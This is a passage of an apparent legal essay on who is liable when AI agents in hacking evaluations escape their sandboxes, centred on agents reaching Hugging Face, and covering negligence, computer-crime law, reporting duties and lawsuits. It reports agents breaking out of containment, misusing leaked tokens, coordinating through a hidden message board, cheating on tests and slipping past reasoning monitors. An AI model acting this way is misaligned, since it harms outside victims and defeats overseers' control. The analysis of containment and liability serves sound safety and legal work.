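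By early July, OpenAI knew far more than anyone outside the company. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and on 5 July they found that agents running ExploitGym had taken over the package service. OpenAI has also disclosed that in late May, in unrelated work, agents found six exposed Hugging Face login tokens and used them to create a repository there. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about this before the July investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, which OpenAI described publicly on 20 July, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. If that escape happened before 7 July, it would be further evidence of what the company knew when it resumed testing.

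OpenAI was probably careless to resume the tests on 7 July, though not because it had failed to find the second flaw in the package service. It had sensibly removed the shared login that the agents had exploited, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could request. But these measures dealt with the last attack and left the agents as able and ready to attack as before. The service could still reach the internet. Some of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI also had a monitor for reading agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. Using that monitor, or waiting until someone understood why the agents had been leaving each other notes, would only have delayed an internal measurement.

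The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is harder to judge. The alert concerned scanning inside the research network, and the on-call staff may have seen no danger to anyone outside. But they already knew that agents were using the package service as a route through the network. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a pause is a small burden, and the staff could have ordered one in June. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, so it is a weak excuse that several teams each knew only part of the story. Failing to pass on warnings can also be negligent in itself.

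AISI had even clearer public warnings when it began its runs on 25 July. OpenAI had published its disclosure four days earlier, and that same day AISI had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a bystander, but it was evidence that agents did not keep to the intended methods.

An evaluator starting a test now could hardly call an escape unforeseeable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke through the simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. These results measure ability, and a capable model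 will not necessarily attack bystanders. But AISI had also found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Unknown flaws, custom and hindsight

OpenAI's best defence is that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, not even the maker of the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. Nobody can repair a flaw that nobody has found, and negligence law does not demand perfect software. This defence is fairly strong for the first escapes, in May.

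The argument that an unknown flaw came as a surprise is weaker when the program in the sandbox was built to find flaws. A reasonable evaluator then has to plan for the failure of any one barrier, for instance by adding a second, independent barrier and watching the run. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level of cyber ability if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra. A developer that has published such an assessment will have great difficulty arguing that it was surprised by an unknown flaw.

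Anthropic and Irregular cannot use this defence. Anthropic says its incidents differ from OpenAI's partly because Claude used a connection that was already open and did not break out of anything. This may count in Claude's favour, but it weakens the position of the people running the test, because an open connection is much easier to find than an unknown flaw.

Custom is another possible defence, since AISI says that testing with open internet access and the developers' filters off had been common practice. Courts take such evidence seriously, because a precaution that nobody in a field takes may be impractical, but they can still find a customary practice careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried reliable sets, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that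 a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The defence would be especially difficult for AISI because, by its own account, it already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the tests that involved hacking.

Since August, there has been something closer to a written standard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that it now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and that it says it follows itself:

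- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The evaluator confirms that each task is solvable in principle.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
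- A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person to any violation and ends the run.

One company's list could become an industry standard if other developers adopt similar terms. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. An evaluator that now leaves the network open unnecessarily, or runs a test unwatched, will have to explain why. The list also gives benchmark authors a reason to state which tasks are solvable, because evaluators must find this out and authors are best placed to tell them.

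The list is much less useful for judging what happened before August. In US federal courts, a victim generally cannot use a defendant's later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, but may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. Anthropic's account of its earlier practice may matter more. It admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in August that detection after the event would not be enough (UKTN, 2026).

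Hindsight makes all these failures look more obvious than they were. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed at which these abilities grew surprised even AISI, whose job is to measure them. Courts are supposed to judge a decision by what was known when someone made it, so the progress reported in December cannot show that anyone was careless in June. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". The second wording is closer to admitting a breach, although the mention of hindsight makes it less than a full admission.

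### Whether more care would have prevented the harm

A victim must also show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. This is easy to show for the tests at Irregular, since Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The case against OpenAI is less simple. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. It offers this as evidence that the new safeguards work, but a victim could use it as evidence that the lack of monitoring led to harm. OpenAI could reply that an alert does not stop a run, since people investigated an alert on 27 June and the run continued. The victim would then have to prove that the second alert would have got a better response. The takeover of the package service between the two alerts makes this likely but not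 certain.

Which monitor the defendant left out also matters. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its three main incidents, the ones that can block a model's actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. An evaluator could therefore truthfully say that using only the second kind would have made no difference in that incident.

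Causation is usually the weak point in a claim against a benchmark author. The attack on Hugging Face would not have happened without ExploitGym, but the victim also has to connect the harm to something the author did carelessly, such as failing to label an impossible task. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks suggest a link. But at AISI some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task, so it would be hard to prove that better labels would have prevented a particular attack.

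### Whether the model's choice breaks the chain of causation

A defendant that was careless may still argue that the model, and not its carelessness, caused the harm. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A careless person is not liable for harm that somebody else's free and deliberate act brought about.
2. Nobody told the model to attack the victim. It chose the target and the method itself.
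3. A choice of this kind is a free and deliberate act.
4. The model's choice therefore breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm.

The second premise is largely true of the attack on Hugging Face, where many agents recorded that they were going outside their task. It is less true of the tests at Irregular. Anthropic says a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack an external system, and its prompts put no limit on where Claude could look for the flag.

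A later act does not usually excuse the original wrongdoer if the danger of that act was the reason to take care. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. Although the boys had acted deliberately, the House of Lords held that the yacht's owner could sue the Home Office, because the officers were there to prevent this kind of escape. A sandbox is also meant to prevent escapes, so an evaluator that secures it badly cannot use the model's escape as an excuse.

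Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar trend in US law on misuse by third parties, which now tends to excuse a defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. They warn that foreseeability is flexible and that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings. This protection seems unlikely to extend to evaluators, because an evaluator has the model on its own machines and can stop it, while a gun manufacturer no longer controls a gun it has sold.

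The third premise does not help the defendant either. If a model's choices are like a person's, the evaluator is in the same position as the officers on the island. If not, the model is more like a machine or an animal, and the person in charge has to guard against its behaviour.

A more subtle version of the argument borrows from employment law. An employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but not for what they do on a "frolic", the legal term for going off on business of their own. Yao compares an agent that departs from its authorised task to an employee on a frolic. The comparison fits the 2026 incidents badly. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the exercises they had been given, although in some cases they tried to stop. Some of OpenAI's agents did put their shared project ahead of their own tasks, which is closer to a frolic.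 Even then, the frolic rule does not protect an employer from liability for its own negligence, such as careless supervision.

### The responsibility gap and California's AB 316

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a broader argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently control it and predict its behaviour. If a machine learns as it operates, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it, and the machine itself cannot be responsible. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible for some of the things such a machine does, and that a society which uses these machines has to face this gap.

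The step about control is questionable. OpenAI could not control or predict each action of hundreds of agents, but it controlled whether they ran, what they could connect to and who was watching, and it could foresee that some would try to get out. Similarly, someone who keeps a guard dog cannot predict whom it will bite but can still shut the gate. Unpredictability is an especially poor excuse for evaluators. They run these tests to find out what a model can do, so they know beforehand that they cannot predict the result and should take more care because of it.

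*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many legal scholars think unpredictability defeats the ordinary rules on causation, but argues that courts already handle similar problems, such as when a doctor makes a mistake and it is uncertain whether the patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Yao accepts that foreseeing failures in general may be enough to establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can show how to allocate fault when several parties contributed. This is a fair objection to treating foreseeability as a complete answer, but it concerns how to divide responsibility and doesn't support the claim that nobody is responsible.

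A smaller gap remains where every party took reasonable care, as in the dental clinic example, and the victim has to rely on a rule that imposes liability without fault. The incidents at Irregular are poor examples of this gap because a simple check would probably have prevented them. A much better example would be a model that escapes through an unknown flaw from a sandbox with several independent barriers and a working monitor.

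A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Yao describes this as ruling out autonomy as a standalone defence. The victim still has to prove negligence or some other ground for the claim, and the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI could therefore tell a Californian court that nobody knew about the flaw in the package service, but could not escape liability by saying that the agents had acted on their own.

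AB 316's wording covers a model's developer and an evaluator that uses the model. It would also cover a benchmark author that runs its own tests, as the ExploitGym team did for its paper, but apparently not one that only writes tasks. That author would have to rely on the ordinary rules about intervening acts, and would usually have a good argument that it had left containment to whoever ran the benchmark. AB 316 applies only where California law governs the claim. A claim against AISI in an English court would depend on cases like *Dorset Yacht*.

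## Computer-crime law and the duty to report

A careless tester may owe compensation without having committed a crime. Guilt under the main computer-crime statutes depends on what a person intended or knew, and in the 2026 incidents nobody appears to have intended to break into a real company. This is a serious obstacle to prosecution in the United States and Britain. It also limits what victims can recover through private claims under the US statute.

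### What the US statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main US federal law against hacking. It protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which means practically every machine on the internet. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access such a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Section 1030(a)(5) contains three separate offences involving damage.

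| Offence | Required intent about the access or transmission | Required intent about the damage | Longest sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C), obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intentional | 10 years, more for serious injury or death |
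| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None | 1 year |

The five- and ten-year maximums for damage apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Claude Opus 4.7's deletion of records clearly meets this definition. Copying Hugging Face's files less clearly does, because the originals remain intact, so section (a)(2) fits that intrusion better.

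Recklessness appears only in (a)(5)(B), where it applies to the damage; the access must be intentional. Someone who deliberately breaks into a hospital's server to look around, knowing that the server is fragile, commits the offence if they crash it. If a person's software accesses the same server by accident, they have not committed the offence, however dangerous the software, because they did not intend the access.

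### Whose intent counts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their target and recorded that they were going outside their task. Even if a court could treat this as the intent the CFAA requires, it would still need a defendant. The Act's definition of a person covers companies, universities and government bodies, and ends with the words "legal or other entity". Reading those words to include a language model would be a stretch, and convicting something that cannot pay a fine or go to prison would achieve little.

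A more promising approach is to attribute the model's conduct to the company, as US courts do when employees commit crimes in the course of their work and partly for their employer's benefit. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Another law professor, Matthew Tokson, thinks courts probably aren't ready to find intent in something that isn't human.

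The people who started the tests intended the agents to break into computers, but only the evaluators' own targets. Under the criminal-law doctrine of transferred intent, a man who shoots at one person and hits another is as guilty as if he had hit the first. The doctrine does not apply here because it requires the original aim to be criminal. Someone who hits a passer-by while firing at a paper target never intended to shoot anybody. He may still be guilty of an offence based on recklessness or negligence, but the CFAA has no offence of reckless or negligent unauthorised access.

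The tests at Irregular are a harder case, because the instructions led the model to a name that belonged to a real company. But Anthropic and Irregular thought the company was fictional, and that mistake is hard to reconcile with intentional access without authorisation.

Intent can also arise after a test has begun. If a staff member sees an agent inside a stranger's system and lets it continue, a prosecutor can argue that the access has become deliberate. US courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took active steps to avoid confirming it. On the published evidence, OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over one of the company's own services, but nobody connected the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. Resuming the tests between those dates was probably careless, but it falls well short of deliberate ignorance.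 Internal records could change this assessment, especially if they show that someone warned that the agents were likely to attack outsiders.

### The Morris worm and the Porsche update

Prosecutors have won a conviction against someone whose program ran out of control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was and meant the program to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), he argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The appeals court held that, under the statute as it then stood, the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

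In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the same Act. Morris put the worm on the network himself, so Schneier's description of it as another experiment "that escaped the lab" is misleading. Morris lost control of how quickly the worm spread, but he meant it to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff were trying, however inadequately, to contain their agents. AISI's case is slightly closer to Morris's because it opened the internet connection on purpose, but its prompts listed which systems the agents could attack.

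The case does help prosecutors against a defendant who deliberately sends a program into strangers' machines. Such a defendant cannot escape liability by saying that the program chose which ones, because Morris didn't pick his victims individually either, and his worm needed no further instructions from him. The evaluators, however, did not intend to enter any stranger's machine.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limitation as a precedent. Porsche sent its customers' cars a software update that caused unintended damage. According to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. The court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, so it assumed that the allegations were true. More importantly, Porsche had meant to reach those cars.

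Schneier also argues that the attack would be an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. In *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED asks Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, about a similar scenario in which a foreign state breaks in intentionally. Chaudhry replies that people would call it espionage and that it would probably violate the CFAA. But that scenario includes intent, which is missing from the case against OpenAI.

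The comparison with Morris is more useful for judging the attack's importance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, called the attack the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm. The foundation treats both as accidents that institutions can learn from, and one can agree while still thinking that only Morris committed a crime.

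### Safeguards switched off and Executive Order 14409

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, make a more careful case for liability, based on the offence of reckless damage. They write that a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk by telling a highly capable model to exploit software flaws when its safeguards were deliberately disabled and it had restricted internet access.

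This may well describe recklessness about whether the model would get out, but the offence requires intentional access, and recklessness matters only for what follows that access. The argument therefore works only if a court treats starting the test as intentionally accessing every computer the agents later reached. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

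The disabled safeguards are also weak evidence of a plan to attack outsiders, since evaluators have a legitimate reason to remove them, but much better evidence that the evaluator knew the network had to contain the model. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and the people who approved the test. They think this record could be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. It could also help a prosecutor, because recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk, and a written assessment proves awareness. Much would depend on whether the company took the precautions the assessment called for.

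Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told the news agency AFP, as eNCA reports, that the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he defines as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. His definition is stricter than the usual test in American criminal law, where a person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and near-certainty usually counts as knowledge. OpenAI's decision to resume on 7 July might meet the usual test for recklessness. Calo's conclusion is still sound, because the CFAA requires more than recklessness about the access itself.

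Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes prosecuting AI hacking a priority but does not change the law. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". A prosecutor must still prove that the access was illegal. An executive order cannot create a crime, but it can make charges more likely where existing offences apply. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the instruction to the Attorney General as ongoing, with no deadline.

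The order also directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The government evidently wants these tests done, which makes it harder to argue that running one is reckless in itself, though the order does not justify running one on a badly secured network.

### Private claims under the Act

Section 1030(g) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation, an injunction or both. Victims often cannot recover purely economic loss in a negligence claim, but the CFAA defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems. A company that had to replace a key stored at Hugging Face could therefore count the time its staff spent on this as a loss.

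The claim must involve at least one of five kinds of harm. For most companies, the relevant one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If an investigator's time costs $100 an hour, 50 hours would be enough. Hugging Face would easily reach this amount, but a business that changed one password in an afternoon would not. Damaging ten or more computers can support a more serious criminal charge, but it is not one of the five harms that allow a private claim. A victim that relies only on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic losses, and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

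A victim who sues must still show that the defendant violated the Act, and so has the same difficulty as a prosecutor in proving intentional access. The lower standard of proof in a civil case helps if the evidence about what staff knew is uncertain, but carelessness does not count as intent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability, but section 1030(g) does not provide a separate claim based on either.

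Congress also excluded claims "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". This matters most to benchmark designers and model developers. If a court regarded the benchmark as software, a victim could not use section 1030(g) to argue that ExploitGym carelessly set an impossible task. The same would probably apply to a claim that OpenAI carelessly trained a model to exceed its limits, although a developer might have to persuade a court that a trained model is software. The exclusion would be less help to an evaluator that left a network open, because that is a mistake in operating equipment rather than in designing software.

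The exclusion applies only to claims under that subsection. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims over the design of a benchmark or a model.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law is more explicit about cases in which the offender chose no particular victim. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, program or data, so an evaluator that deliberately sent an agent to break into strangers' machines could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the machines.

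Section 3 covers a person who does an act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. It also covers impairing programs or the reliability of data, and blocking access to programs or data. Doing an act includes causing someone or something else to do it, which fits an evaluator that starts an agent. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two for section 1.

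Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the intent required by section 1 appears to be missing. The firm sees a possible gap in the law because it is unclear whether, or when, negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be a crime. Section 3 does little to fill this gap because its recklessness requirement applies to the impairment, as in the US offence of reckless damage, and the person must already know that the act is unauthorised.

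In AISI's tests, staff had limited the agents' targets in the prompts. They may have accepted too much risk by allowing an open connection, but that is not the same as knowing that the agents would act without permission. If the staff had noticed the agents targeting outsiders and let them continue, sections 1 and 3 would have been much more relevant, but they stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert. The victims' location would not have prevented a prosecution, because the location of either the accused or the affected computer can provide the necessary link with Britain.

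### What developers had to report

California's frontier AI law, which the legislature passed as *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. It applies to companies that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

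- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
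- A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage, so the first three kinds do not apply. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit exploits, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore describes the exclusion more broadly than the law does.

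The fourth kind is therefore arguable. A regulator could say the agents tried to subvert monitoring by using a hidden message board and trying to learn how a judge would check their answers. OpenAI could answer that using a forbidden channel is not necessarily deception, and that an attack on one company did not show a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. The law probably did not require a report, but its exception for evaluations is not the main reason.

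The same law also requires OpenAI to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must send the state summaries of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The July intrusion ought to affect those assessments even if it was not a reportable incident.

These duties fall on developers, so neither Irregular nor the academics who wrote ExploitGym had to report an escape under them. The law also did not require anyone to warn victims, since incident reports go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests. California's data-breach law does require notification, but that duty generally falls on the company that held the data, which in July was the victim. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

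The European Union's AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents can include death, injury, serious harm to property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It is unclear whether the July intrusion qualified. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the agents. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which makes the exemption less certain. Whether the intrusion qualified would also depend on what data the agents took and how serious the harm was.

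### Investigations and lawsuits so far

Nobody appears to have brought criminal charges over any of the incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that his company would not take legal action at that time, and later called for changes to US law. State authorities and an advocacy group have gone further, mostly under consumer-protection law, which avoids some of the difficulty over intent.

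In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve evidence and to stop the type of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under its deceptive-trade-practices law. It demands records of safety measures, earlier intrusions and the use of ExploitGym, and the name of every employee who had raised concerns about model testing. The answers could show whether OpenAI had warnings that it has not disclosed.

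In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and asked OpenAI for internal communications by 1 October, as Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley accused the company of withholding details from its technical report and giving the outside reviewers too little information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

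Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages. LASST alleges a violation of California's anti-hacking law but brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law. It says it has the right to sue because it diverted staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, but OpenAI can dispute whether the facts are comparable.

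The state's anti-hacking law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or cause[s] to be accessed" a computer, according to the complaint as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That wording suits a case about AI agents better than the federal statute does. LASST also relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but AB 316 does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Even if that is true, OpenAI may say it knew only about misbehaviour on its own network, not about access to anyone else's. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

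California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His case depends less on the agents' intent because it alleges unfair business practices and deceiving the public as well as unlawful conduct. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports an allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily limited disclosures. If the allegation about testing is true and those incidents involved attempts to reach outside systems, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

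OpenAI said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Neither lawsuit names Anthropic, Irregular or AISI as a defendant, although models under their control also attacked outsiders. Being singled out is not a defence to California's allegations, though it may be a fair complaint about enforcement priorities.

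## Liability without fault: should the tester pay even when it was careful?

An evaluator might seal its network, add a second barrier and watch every run, yet a model could still escape through a flaw nobody knew about. The victim would have no claim in negligence, and no prosecutor could show intent. The victim would have a claim under strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply strict liability to people who keep wild animals or blast rock with dynamite. Since July 2026, several lawyers and legislators have argued that it should cover AI developers too.

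### From a reservoir to a sandbox

In *Rylands v Fletcher*, the House of Lords ruled in 1868 on a reservoir that Rylands, a mill owner, had built near Fletcher's coal mine. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) recounts that the excavation exposed five blocked mineshafts. Nobody knew that the shafts were poorly filled or that they connected with Fletcher's workings. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher closed the mine. Fletcher won even though Rylands had not known about the connection.

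Mr Justice Blackburn had stated the rule in a lower court. Anyone who, for their own purposes, brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there "at his peril", and is normally liable for the natural consequences of its escape. A hacking test fits this wording well. The evaluator runs a capable model for its own purposes, removes the filters and relies on a sandbox because the model could do damage outside it. The unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service also resembles the hidden mineshafts.

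Later judges made the rule much narrower. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), a tannery was not liable for solvent that had seeped into a drinking-water borehole, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage. This limit would not help an evaluator much, since a break-in is a foreseeable kind of harm even if the route is unexpected.

*Transco v Stockport* (2003) is a bigger obstacle for victims. A pipe supplying water to a block of flats leaked and washed away the ground supporting a gas main. The House of Lords rejected the gas company's claim because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land and not exceptionally dangerous. A hacking test might count as unusual and dangerous enough, but the judges also confirmed that the rule protects only interests in land, and a model that copies a company's files does not affect the company's land.

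A court might also find that nothing escaped. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), fire spread from a store of tyres, and the Court of Appeal refused to apply the rule partly because the tyres themselves had stayed where they were. If OpenAI's models kept running on the company's own computers and only their commands reached Hugging Face, a court could reason the same way.

UK Human Rights Blog concludes that English courts probably won't adapt the rule to escaped AI agents, because most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim. That is a sensible prediction about the 2026 incidents, but the victim of a careful tester would have no negligence claim. The blog suggests that trespass to goods, meaning interference with someone's belongings, could fill some gaps. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable on this basis for infecting a critic's phones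 with spyware. But the infection was deliberate, and no court has yet applied the idea to an unintended intrusion.

### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts developed *Rylands* into a rule that does not depend on land. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Many states still use an older six-factor test, under which courts also consider whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

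In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Duke law professor Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category alongside blasting and nuclear waste. The guardrails on these models are bound to be imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers remains however careful the developer is. Porcaro calls the OpenAI case "a perfect example".

The easiest condition to satisfy is that the activity is not in common use. Only a few developers, public institutes and specialist firms test the most capable models with their safeguards off. AISI's remark that open internet access had been common practice refers to this small group, and an activity such as blasting can be routine among specialists without being in common use. The condition would be much harder to meet if a court defined the activity as using an AI agent, because many ordinary businesses use them.

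It is more doubtful that a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. Some risk remains after almost any precaution, so Porcaro's point about imperfect guardrails is not enough to show this. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for shipping the chemical. The leak had come from carelessness rather than anything unavoidable about the chemical, so negligence law could deal with it.

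Irregular's tests are similar, because a basic check of the network would probably have prevented the break-ins. AISI's agents acted against outsiders at a high rate, in 10 of 122 runs, but AISI had chosen to leave the internet connection open. OpenAI's case fits the condition better, since its agents got through a flaw unknown even to the software's maker, but OpenAI could have used a network with no outside connection. A claimant would have to show that the danger remains serious in a properly isolated test, and the 2026 incidents provide little evidence of that because none of the tests was properly isolated. The claim may become stronger as models improve, since GPT-6.2 Astra has already broken through a network that AISI had hardened.

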